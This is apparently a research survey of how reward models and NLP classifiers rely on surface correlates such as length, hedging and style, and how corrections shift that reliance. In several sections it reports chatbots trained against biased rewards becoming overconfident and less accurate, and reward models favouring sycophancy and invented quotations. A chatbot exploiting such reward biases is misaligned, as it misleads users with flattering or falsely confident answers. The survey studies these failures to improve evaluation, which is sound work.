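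They trained two simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected responses by style. One used only how often each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", appeared in a response. The other used only the response's length, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, density of punctuation and number of sentences. They also had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrase every response and then rescored six reward models on the paraphrases. From these checks and a comparison of word overlap, they conclude that reward models "do not rely on superficial template cues."

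| Scorer | Accuracy | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| Function words only | 61.4–65.0% | Three subject areas |
| Five measures of style only | 62.4–64.9% | Three subject areas |
| Reward models, original responses | 59.5–68.0% | Averages of six models |
| Reward models, paraphrased responses | 58.3–67.1% | Averages of six models |
| Gemini-3-Flash without the user's history | 72.4–75.9% | Three subject areas |
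| Gemini-3-Flash with the user's list of points | 97.8–99.1% | Three subject areas |

Style alone did about as well as the six reward models. Neither style classifier exceeded 65%, which Ma and colleagues take as reassurance that style doesn't explain the reward models' scores. But those scores were only 59.5 to 68.0%, and guessing gives 50%.

The comparison may understate how well style predicts which response was chosen. Each feature describes a single response, so the classifiers probably judged responses one at a time, whereas a reward model only has to rank two of them. Suppose the style scores of chosen and rejected responses are normally distributed with equal spread, independent within a pair, and $d$ standard deviations apart on average. A classifier then labels single responses correctly with probability $\Phi(d/2)$ and ranks pairs correctly with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt 2)$, where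 $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 61 to 65% on single responses becomes about 66 to 71% on pairs.

This doesn't establish that the reward models use style. The classifiers learned which style tended to win from the benchmark's own pairs, but the reward models weren't trained on those pairs and could prefer the styles that tended to lose.

The paraphrasing check is better evidence because it changes the responses and measures the effect on the reward models. Accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points, which suggests that the models do not depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can also keep the length, the order of points, the amount of detail and the level of confidence. Ma and colleagues infer that paraphrasing erased the template because chosen and rejected responses then shared fewer words. But lower word overlap means that the two responses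 became less alike, not that paraphrasing removed the features that already distinguished them. Running the style classifiers again on the paraphrased responses would have been more informative. The baseline figures are also inconsistent. One reward model averages 62.0% on the original responses in this check but 68.5% in the benchmark's main results, a gap about three times the largest change from paraphrasing.

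The comparison of word overlap does little to rule out a superficial cue. Chosen and rejected responses had a moderate overlap score of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a score near 1 would not rule out such a cue, since a cue can be as short as the hedge that Fein and colleagues added, which was only a few words long.

The benchmark's main results also amount to a partial-input baseline, although Ma and colleagues do not present them as one. The reward models are given the question and the responses but nothing else about the user, yet Gemini-3-Flash picks the right response about three times in four. Ma and colleagues explain this by saying that personal wishes partly overlap with what people generally want. Their human ratings support this explanation. On a five-point scale, annotators rated the right responses 0.3 to 0.7 points higher for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness in every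 subject area. It is reasonable for a reward model to respond to general quality, but on this benchmark general quality is a correlate of the target, so a score of 75% without the user's history is not evidence that a model can personalize.

### Searching for features nobody listed

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for candidate correlates. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and proposes up to five surface patterns for each batch. It writes each pattern, such as a response having more than 300 words, as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks the code against the examples and sends faulty lines back for correction.

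After removing duplicates, the program runs each pattern on the whole sample. It measures association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label among examples with the pattern divided by the odds among examples without it. The program keeps a pattern if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant in one part of the data, and again in a held-out part. For a sample of 5,000 MNLI examples, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after checking and deduplication. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored highest, including word overlap and negation, both known from earlier research.

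They then tested whether trained models used those ten patterns. They had GPT-4o edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, then measured how far the model's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a better-trained successor, on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.01), which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association does not guarantee use. The general point is right, but this example is weak because it rests on only 27 edited pairs. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as the 7.9 points for negation, which passed with 421 pairs.

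They audited RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, by searching each of its six subsets separately for features that predict whether a response was chosen or rejected.

| Subset | Features found | Examples, with odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | Rejected: over 300 words (6.39), more than 3 bullet points (6.11), the phrase "In summary," (4.94) |
| Safety | 61 | Chosen: a refusal phrase when the prompt concerns personal information (161), apologies (25.5) |
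| Math | 4 | Chosen: "let me help you solve this step by step" (22.7), "step by step" (3.75) |
| Factuality | 3 | Chosen: Markdown headers (2.83). Rejected: words such as "renowned" (1.56) |
| Ties | 195 | Rejected: much longer than the prompt (2.00). Chosen: names of Harry Potter houses (3.60) |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None among 95 candidates |

An odds ratio is hard to judge without knowing how common rejected responses are. Ravuru and Srivastava do not state this, but their other figures make the ratios interpretable. In Focus, 82% of responses over 300 words were rejected. Given the odds ratio of 6.39, about 42% of shorter responses must have been rejected. A reward model that disliked long answers would therefore have a real advantage in that subset. In Factuality, responses with headers were less likely to be rejected, so a preference for plain or elaborate formatting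 would help in one subset and hurt in another, and an average over the subsets could hide both effects.

When someone asks for a stranger's private details, refusing is usually the right answer, so a refusal feature like "I'm sorry, but I can't" is almost part of the target. The feature becomes a problem if a model scores apologies highly when there is nothing to refuse. Detecting that requires prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The Harry Potter feature is probably an accident of one or a few prompts about the books. The statistical test treats responses as independent, so many responses to the same prompt can make a quirk of that prompt look like a general pattern.

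Ravuru and Srivastava describe the search as recovering known biases of reward models, but did not run a reward model in this part of the study, so the results show only which cues are available on RewardBench 2.

### What a clean search leaves open

The search found nothing in the subset on precise instruction following. Ravuru and Srivastava note that there could be no surface cue, or none that their one-line tests can express. Such tests work well for counts, lengths and lists of words, but they cannot capture a topic, a general style, or whether an answer sounds like an expert's. They can detect confidence only partly, since a word list would catch "I'm not sure" but not the difference between a flat statement and a tentative one. None of the features they report for RewardBench 2 concerns hedging, so their audit gives little reason to dismiss the confidence explanation.

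The strength of the classifier also matters. On Personalized RewardBench, the style classifiers never exceeded 65%, while Gemini-3-Flash reached nearly 76% without seeing the user's history. An auditor who ran only the simple classifiers would have greatly underestimated how well a model could do without the information that defines the target. The partial-input baseline should therefore be at least as capable as the reward model under test, and ideally the same model retrained on the partial input.

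A search that finds nothing is still some evidence against an unlisted correlate. In the worked example, the prior for such a correlate times its chance of passing was 0.09. If a search that would detect it half the time finds nothing, that product drops to 0.045. The posterior for an unlisted correlate then falls from 0.15 to 0.08, and the posterior for quality rises from 0.48 to 0.52. The search does not test confidence, which was already on the list and needs its own measurement. Repeating a search is cheap. Ravuru and Srivastava reran the discovery stages on MNLI with an open-weight model in about half an hour for roughly $3.

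### Whether balancing can finish the job

When an audit finds a correlate, the usual remedy is to add, edit or delete items until the correlate no longer predicts the label. Researchers disagree about how much this can achieve.

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single simple feature gives any information about the label, so that $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$ when there are two labels. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a negative or sarcastic one, so a competent reader would not judge by the word alone. They accept that a system meant only to classify real reviews accurately should use the word, but they think a test of whether a machine understands reviews has to make the word uninformative about the label.

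They also explain why ordinary data collection will not meet the standard. Imagine someone who draws reviews from a perfectly balanced source but, on finding "amazing" in a negative review, throws it back with probability $r$. All the positive reviews with the word survive, along with a fraction $1-r$ of the negative ones. The share of surviving "amazing" reviews that are positive is then

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

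Even a slight bias of $r = 0.1$ raises this to 52.6%. Under the strict threshold for 28,000 words, detecting that bias would take about 9,000 occurrences, so a small dataset can appear unbiased when it isn't. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias detectable but does not reduce it. Editing items after collection can reduce it under conditions that Gardner and colleagues derive, but careless edits can strengthen a correlate instead.

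Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to the standard because balancing too little leaves spurious correlations in the data and balancing too much discards meaningful signal. Suppose a set has four invented reviews, with "good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, and the set satisfies the condition for a competency problem. A rule that looks at pairs of words still labels every review correctly. An auditor could call that rule a shortcut and balance pairs as well, then triples, and so on. But if every combination up to the whole text is equally common with both labels, the text carries no information about the label, and even a model that understands the text can only guess.

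The dilemma applies to anyone who wants to remove all correlates, but a test designer rarely needs to. A test of reward models only has to remove the correlates that a model might plausibly have learned to rely on, and there are far fewer of those. Discarding signal also does less harm in a test than in training data, because no model needs to learn from the test. A test can therefore separate length from quality even though longer answers often are better. The objection is stronger when a correlate is part of what makes an answer good. For example, removing every difference in detail between right and wrong answers could remove some of the quality that the test is meant to measure.

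In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) continue Schwartz's earlier argument, contending that balanced training data hides subtle correlates and makes it harder to study how models deal with them. They propose training on data in which the correlates are strong and testing on items where those correlates fail. One of their methods selects test items that a partial-input baseline cannot solve. On such items from MNLI, a large RoBERTa model scored 79.7% after training on the full data. Its score dropped to 68.2% when they removed similar items from the training data, but stayed at 79.7% when they removed the same number at random.

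They repeated this on Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose creators had tried to reduce such correlates. Accuracy fell from 34.9% to 16.0%, against 34.1% with random removal. Guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so the model had learned something from the hypotheses that pointed to wrong answers. This supports the view that efforts to clean a dataset leave usable correlates behind. But Schwartz co-wrote both papers, so the support is not independent. The result also comes from models trained on this dataset, and removing one correlate from training data can lead a model to adopt another.

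Their method of selecting items is useful even to a tester who can't control training. The tester can run a partial-input baseline on the test and report the reward model's accuracy separately on the pairs the baseline gets wrong, rather than trying to balance the test perfectly. A reward model that relied on the same cues would do badly on those pairs. Ma and colleagues could have answered the question about style much more directly with this split. Mislabeled items tend to collect among the baseline's errors, so the tester should check those labels by hand before treating a low score as a failure of the model.

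## When removing one correlate moves reliance to another

Developers who find that a reward model relies on length usually try to correct it, for example by rebalancing the training pairs or subtracting a length term from the score. If the corrected model then passes a length-decorrelated test, the correction has probably reduced its reliance on length. But the correction may also have increased the model's reliance on confidence, or changed what a chatbot learns when trained with the model's scores, and a length test would not detect either change.

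### Why reliance moves

Suppose a model cannot yet judge quality and predicts it from length and confidence. Each has a correlation of $r = 0.5$ with quality, and the two have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ with each other. The best linear prediction gives each of them the weight

$$w = \frac{r}{1+\rho} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If a developer removes length and retrains the model, the best weight on confidence rises to $r = 1/2$, because confidence carries some of the same information as length. By the earlier formula for how often a correlate picks the better answer, accuracy falls only from 69.6% to 66.7%. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, the weight on confidence would stay at 1/2 and accuracy would fall further, from 75% to 66.7%. So the more the correlates overlap, the more reliance moves from one to the other. Some overlap is normal, since two correlates with nothing in common except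 their link to quality would still have a correlation of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ here.

A correction can also act on the score without any retraining of the reward model. The effect then shows up in the chatbot that developers train with the corrected score. Such training usually penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its starting behavior, with a strength $\beta$. The ideal result is a chatbot that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

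$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting chatbot and $R$ is the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* works this out for a simple case in which $R$ is a weighted sum of features, such as length and confidence, that are jointly normal in the starting chatbot's answers. If each feature has variance 1, subtracting $k$ times length from the score moves the average of feature $j$ by

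$$\Delta_j = -\frac{k\,\rho_j}{\beta},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between length and feature $j$ in the starting chatbot's answers. If its longer answers hedge more, $\rho_j$ is negative for confidence, and penalizing length makes the trained chatbot sound more confident. If its longer answers are also better, the same penalty lowers quality.

This formula does not include the weight that the reward model puts on confidence. A chatbot can therefore become more confident under a length penalty even if the reward model ignores confidence, so the change alone does not show what the reward model relies on.

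### Classifiers with a second, hidden cue

The most controlled evidence that retraining moves a model's reliance from one correlate to another comes from classifiers much weaker than current models. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six small tasks and planted two cues in each. They corrected BERT for one cue and measured how its reliance on the other changed, with the second cue representing a correlate that developers don't know about.

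Three of the tasks used pairs of number sequences. In one, the model had to say whether the first number of the first sequence was larger than the first number of the second. The known cue was a token, with a "1" somewhere in the sequences for one label and a "2" for the other. The hidden cue was an overlap between the two sequences. Their last numbers matched for one label, and their second-to-last numbers matched for the other. The remaining tasks used sentences. For example, the model had to recognize that "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness" mean the same thing.

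They compared three correction methods, all starting from the predictions of a classifier that uses only the known cue. *Reweighting* gives less weight to training examples that this classifier gets right. *Product of experts* combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model gains little by learning the same cue. *Confidence regularization* trains the main model to be less confident on examples where the cue reveals the label.

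Before correction, BERT's predictions agreed with the known cue 85 to 99% of the time, where 50% would mean the cue had no influence. Reweighting and product of experts reduced this to 47 to 50% on every task. The next table gives the agreement with the hidden cue.

| Task | Before correction | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
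| Larger sum of five numbers | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| Divisibility of a sum | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| Commonsense pronouns | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% |

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased it in only three and slightly reduced it in the others, although Ravichander and colleagues write that correction consistently increases it. Confidence regularization also removed less of the reliance on the known cue, leaving agreement with that cue at 68% on the commonsense task. On the first task, it lowered accuracy on examples without either cue from 94.5% to 85.5%.

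After reweighting, BERT followed the hidden cue almost every time on the commonsense task, but it scored 51% on examples without cues, which is about chance. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that decorrelated the token cue but left the overlap in place.

Reliance moved most when the task was too hard for BERT. In a further experiment with no hidden cue, reweighting raised accuracy on the first task from 87% to 96%, because BERT could learn to compare two numbers once the token no longer predicted the answer. On the divisibility and commonsense tasks, accuracy stayed near 50% with every correction. Whether removing a correlate helps therefore depends partly on whether the model can learn the target. As the researchers added more mislabeled examples to the synonym task, models corrected by reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden cue. Preference data also contains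 many disputed labels, so this effect may matter for reward models.

The datasets were artificial and had two strong cues. The researchers tried only one larger model, DeBERTa-large, which behaved similarly. The results show that a correction can move reliance almost completely to another cue, but they give little evidence of how often this happens with natural data.

Li and colleagues reported the same problem in image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). They made pictures of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object usually matched the type of car. Several methods for removing shortcuts reduced reliance on one of these cues but increased reliance on the other. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, where one of the shortcuts was a watermark.

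### Reward models whose developers corrected for length

The length results from Fein and colleagues show a related but different failure. Their oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, was near chance when right and wrong answers had similar lengths, and did much better when the right answer was padded. The newer models described earlier relied on length in the opposite direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* classifies this as overcorrection, but notes that a shift to an unmeasured correlate would also fit the results.

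Fein and colleagues also found other biases in most or all of the five models, including two that they describe as new. One is a preference for answers in a certain position, for example in a multiple-choice list. The other is a tendency to score text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles a particular language model's writing.

They then tried to remove each bias from the finished reward models by editing their internal activations. For length, they fed a model verbose and concise versions of the same correct solutions and recorded the activations in its final layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\mathbf p$, scaled to length 1, that roughly represents verbosity. The correction subtracts the part of each new activation $\mathbf h$ that lies along this direction,

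$$\mathbf h_{\text{null}} = \mathbf h - (\mathbf p^\top \mathbf h)\,\mathbf p,$$

and the model computes its score from what remains.

This worked for length, hedging and position. It narrowed the score gap between padded and concise correct answers both in the DeBERTa model, which had favored padding, and in the newer models, which had penalized it. The hedging result is more encouraging, because after the correction each model preferred the direct version of an answer on questions where it could rank right answers above wrong ones, and the hedged version on questions where it could not. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly.

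The same method did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user, or for sensitivity to a language model's style. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases depend on context and overlap with quality and with each other. Agreement is appropriate when the user is correct, so removing a single direction for "agreement" would remove legitimate approval along with flattery. If developers correct the biases that are easy to remove and then test for those, the remaining biases are likely to be harder to measure as well as harder to remove.

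### A length penalty that made a chatbot less accurate

*Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares two lead authors with the work by Fein and colleagues, tests how correcting the reward affects the chatbot trained on it. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, using one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was the reward model's output minus $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. At $\lambda = 8$, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. They trained four chatbots at each value of $\lambda$, changing only the random seed.

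They then tested the chatbots on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. On TriviaQA, each chatbot also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
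| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |

The last row is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy about where they started, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty shortened answers without making the model worse.

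The researchers interpret the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and hedges are easy to cut when shortening an answer. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the chatbot's reward had come to depend more on confidence. By the formula above, a length penalty could raise confidence even if the reward model ignored confidence. To separate the explanations, one could train another chatbot with the penalty but no reward model, stop when its answers average 170 tokens, and check whether its confidence has risen as much.

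The chatbot became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because the interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ is wide. The experiment used one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded the TriviaQA answers. The researchers did not count refusals, although they think a rise in refusals is an unlikely explanation for the loss.

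Rewarding brevity might also have increased sycophancy. In a separate analysis, the researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to forum posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users had judged that they had. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, there was no clear trend in how often the chatbot abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it (58%, 65% and 60% at the three settings), so a link between two correlates does not ensure that removing one moves reliance to the other.

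The reward model offered many other ways to gain reward. The paper cites an independent audit by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote responses to add a feature without changing their length. The same reward model gave higher scores to responses with 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger language model rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials. They caution that a chatbot will not necessarily learn to exploit such a preference.

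### Published corrections when the reward model selects answers

Developers also use reward models for best-of-$N$ selection, which picks the highest-scoring of $N$ answers to a prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses it to re-test two published corrections for length on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues studied. One is Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction from the activations. The other, a calibration method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, fits a curve to score against length over many answers and subtracts it from the scores.

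On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. These figures pool answers to all the prompts, but best-of-$N$ selection compares only answers to the same prompt, where the results were different. In the table, a win rate above 50% means a judge preferred the answers the corrected model chose to those the original chose, after adjusting for length.

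| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation with length: original | After calibration | After removing direction | Win rate: calibration | Win rate: removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
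| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer models favored shorter answers to the same prompt, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. A likely reason is that some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores. This makes scores rise more steeply with length across pooled prompts than within a single prompt, so subtracting the pooled curve removes too much. On grade-school math problems, calibration pushed the same four models toward longer answers instead, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

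Removing a direction brought the correlation with length closer to zero in every model on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate in four of them. But the two models that ended nearest to zero, DeBERTa and AllenAI, had the largest gain and the largest loss in win rate, so a near-zero correlation did not predict whether the chosen answers would be better. The researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so the losses could come from overcorrection or from the models relying on another correlate instead.

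The comparison between the two methods deserves some caution because the researchers who made it had helped develop the better-performing one. They also ran the calibration at its default strength. Its developers' own implementation uses the same default, but those developers had found that a somewhat higher setting worked best on one benchmark.

The paper then surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of the five this emerged only in the re-tests above. Of the other 25, 12 report that the resulting chatbot or selected answers improved, but not what happened to a stated list of other correlates. The remaining 13 don't measure the change in quality after optimization. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimized chatbot's answers. The corrections may have worked, but their published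 results don't show whether a bias went away or moved.

### Two theorems about fixed test sets

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable when researchers test a correction only on a fixed set of answers. Its first theorem shows that no score computed from such a set, including accuracy on RM-Bench, can always determine both whether using the corrected reward model will make a chatbot better or worse and whether it will shift another correlate. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

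The proof uses the simple case from the start of this section. The original reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. In the fixed test set, the three features have no correlation with each other. The proof then considers four starting chatbots whose answers differ only in how length relates to the other two features. With $\beta = 1$, the effects of the correction on the trained chatbot are:

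| In the starting chatbot, longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally confident, worse ($\rho = 0,\ -0.5$) | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Less confident, worse ($\rho = -0.5,\ -0.5$) | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, but confidence shifts |
| Less confident, slightly better ($\rho = -0.5,\ 0.1$) | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| Equally confident, better ($\rho = 0,\ 0.5$) | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

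The reward model and the test set are the same in every row, so every test score is the same too. (The published proof makes longer answers more confident where this table makes them less confident, so confidence falls there instead of rising. The paper counts a shift in either direction as substitution, and the argument works both ways.)

The starting chatbot varies across the four rows, but the corrected reward model always computes confidence plus quality. A fixed test that decorrelated confidence from quality would reveal that the reward model gives weight to confidence. The theorem therefore limits what a test can show about the consequences of using a reward model. It does not show that fixed tests cannot detect which correlates a model relies on, which is what a decorrelated test is for.

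It also depends on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the starting chatbot. If they are sampled from that chatbot and $\beta$ is known, the tester can estimate the outcome by weighting higher-scoring answers more heavily. The estimate becomes unreliable when training would favor answers that the starting chatbot rarely gives.

Fixed tests can still help predict the results of optimizing against a reward model. Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a chatbot against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-$N$ selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning.

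Accuracy on pairs also ignores the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but affects training in the same way as halving $\beta$, so the chatbot moves further from its starting behavior. A correction that changes the spread of the scores can therefore change the trained chatbot even if every test pair keeps the same ranking.

By the second theorem, researchers can tell the four outcomes apart if they measure true quality and every listed correlate in the chatbot's answers, both after training with the original reward and after training with the corrected one. This is close to true by definition, since the paper defines the outcomes by those changes. The theorem is useful mainly because it specifies what to measure. It covers only the listed correlates, and it compares averages, so it would miss a correction that made some answers much more confident and others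 much less. In practice, testers also have to estimate quality, and a judge that favors the same traits as the reward model may approve of the same mistakes.

### Testing a reward model under optimization

To check whether reliance has moved, a tester can optimize against the reward model and measure features that the correction did not target. Best-of-$N$ selection is the easiest way to do this because it requires no training. The tester can generate 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts and compare the answer the reward model scores highest with the average of all 16. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeating the test with starting chatbots from two different model families.

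Selection makes small preferences easier to see. If scores and confidence are jointly normal among answers to the same prompt, with correlation $r$, the confidence of the highest-scoring of 16 answers will average $1.77r$ standard deviations above the mean, because the largest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77. A correlation of only 0.1 would produce a shift of 0.18 standard deviations. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 0.045, so the tester would usually detect the shift.

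A rise in confidence is not necessarily a fault, since correct answers are often more confident and a model that tracks quality would select more of them. A tester can look separately at prompts where all 16 answers are wrong. The reward model has no correct answer to find there, so a consistent preference for the most confident one is hard to justify. On prompts where every answer is right, the tester can check whether the selected answers are longer, more flattering or more elaborately formatted without being better.

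If a correction lowers quality, the paper suggests repeating the test with only part of the correction, for example by subtracting a quarter, half or three-quarters of the length term. If one of these versions does better than the original reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something that helped identify good answers, and a weaker version won't solve the problem.

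Selection can only show which of the starting chatbot's existing answers the reward model scores higher. An answer style that appears once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about once in the 8,000 answers from 500 prompts, too rarely to affect an average. Reinforcement learning can make that style common if it scores well, so a developer who plans to train a chatbot with the reward model should also do a short training run and measure the same features again.

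## What training on data built like the test repairs

When a model fails a decorrelated test, developers can train it on items like the ones it got wrong. If it then passes, the training may have repaired its behavior in every case where the correlate misleads, or only on items built like those in the test.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used this remedy to study challenge sets. They took a model trained on ordinary data, fine-tuned it on a small number of challenge examples, and tested it on held-out examples of both kinds. If the model then does well on both, they conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model has a weakness that a few challenge examples cannot fix. If the score on ordinary data falls, the two datasets conflict, for instance because one contains a cue that the other lacks.

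They found all three outcomes. Two of their challenge sets add an empty phrase to the second sentence of an inference item, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". The phrase doesn't change the right answer, but it had lowered accuracy. After training on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the original training set, one model recovered over 90% of the loss on both sets and still did well on ordinary items. Training on misspelled sentences hardly helped, even for a version of the model that read individual characters. On a set about numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but accuracy on ordinary items fell substantially. The result was similar for Adversarial SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. Training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap, but performance on ordinary questions fell by about 7%.

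### Two explanations of a closed gap

A model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples, so Liu, Schwartz and Smith looked more closely at the numerical set. They found that three simple rules could get over 80% of it right. About 35% of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". A model that learned this association would get a third of the set right without comparing any numbers. In Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always comes last, and the test's creators had already shown that models trained on such passages learn to ignore the last sentence.

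In both cases the drop in ordinary accuracy revealed the new rule, but such a rule need not cause a drop. Ordinary text almost never contains "and false is not true", so a model could learn to ignore that exact phrase and remain just as accurate elsewhere. It would close the gap while still treating "not" in other sentences as a sign of contradiction. The held-out challenge items contain the same phrase, so they cannot distinguish this model from one that has stopped relying on negation.

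Liu, Schwartz and Smith interpret the quick recovery as evidence that the training data had a gap that was easy to fill. This is a reasonable explanation of why the models had failed, but it explains less about what they learned from the 100 examples. The models would get the same score whether the examples filled the gap or the models learned a regularity of the challenge set. Distinguishing the two requires items that vary negation in some other way, which the next section covers.

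### Training on edited examples

People's edits vary more than a fixed phrase does, so training on them might give a more general repair. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI items so that a different label became correct. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Contrast sets are built in much the same way, but here the researchers also trained on the results. *PairCFR* (2024), which uses the same data, reports 2,440 reviews with one revision each and 2,266 SNLI items with four revisions each.

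Anything the workers leave alone should stop predicting the label. If a worker turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, the word "horror" appears once with each label. In the original reviews, genre helped predict the label. A small recurrent network trained only on original reviews scored 79.3% on other original reviews but 55.7% on revised ones. Networks trained on both kinds did nearly as well on each kind as networks trained on that kind alone.

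For SNLI, some workers revised the premise and others the hypothesis. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on different combinations.

| Training data | Original items | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
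| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The two training sets can be compared fairly because each has 8,300 items. Training mostly on revisions raised accuracy by 20 points on revised premises and 3.5 points on revised hypotheses, but lowered it by 4.3 points on original items. Even training on half a million original items gave lower accuracy on revised premises than training on the mixed set.

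But the gains depended heavily on which sentence the workers had revised. A model trained on revised premises scored 66.3% on new revised premises but only 50.1% on revised hypotheses, lower than a model trained on half as many original items. A developer who tested only on revised premises would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline on revised hypotheses.

The design did directly repair one flaw, that models could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In the items with revised premises, each hypothesis appears with two different labels, so it is little help without the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier that had scored 69% on SNLI fell to 44% when Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton retrained it on the combined data. When they left out the original items, its score fell another 11.6 points, below that of always choosing the most common label.

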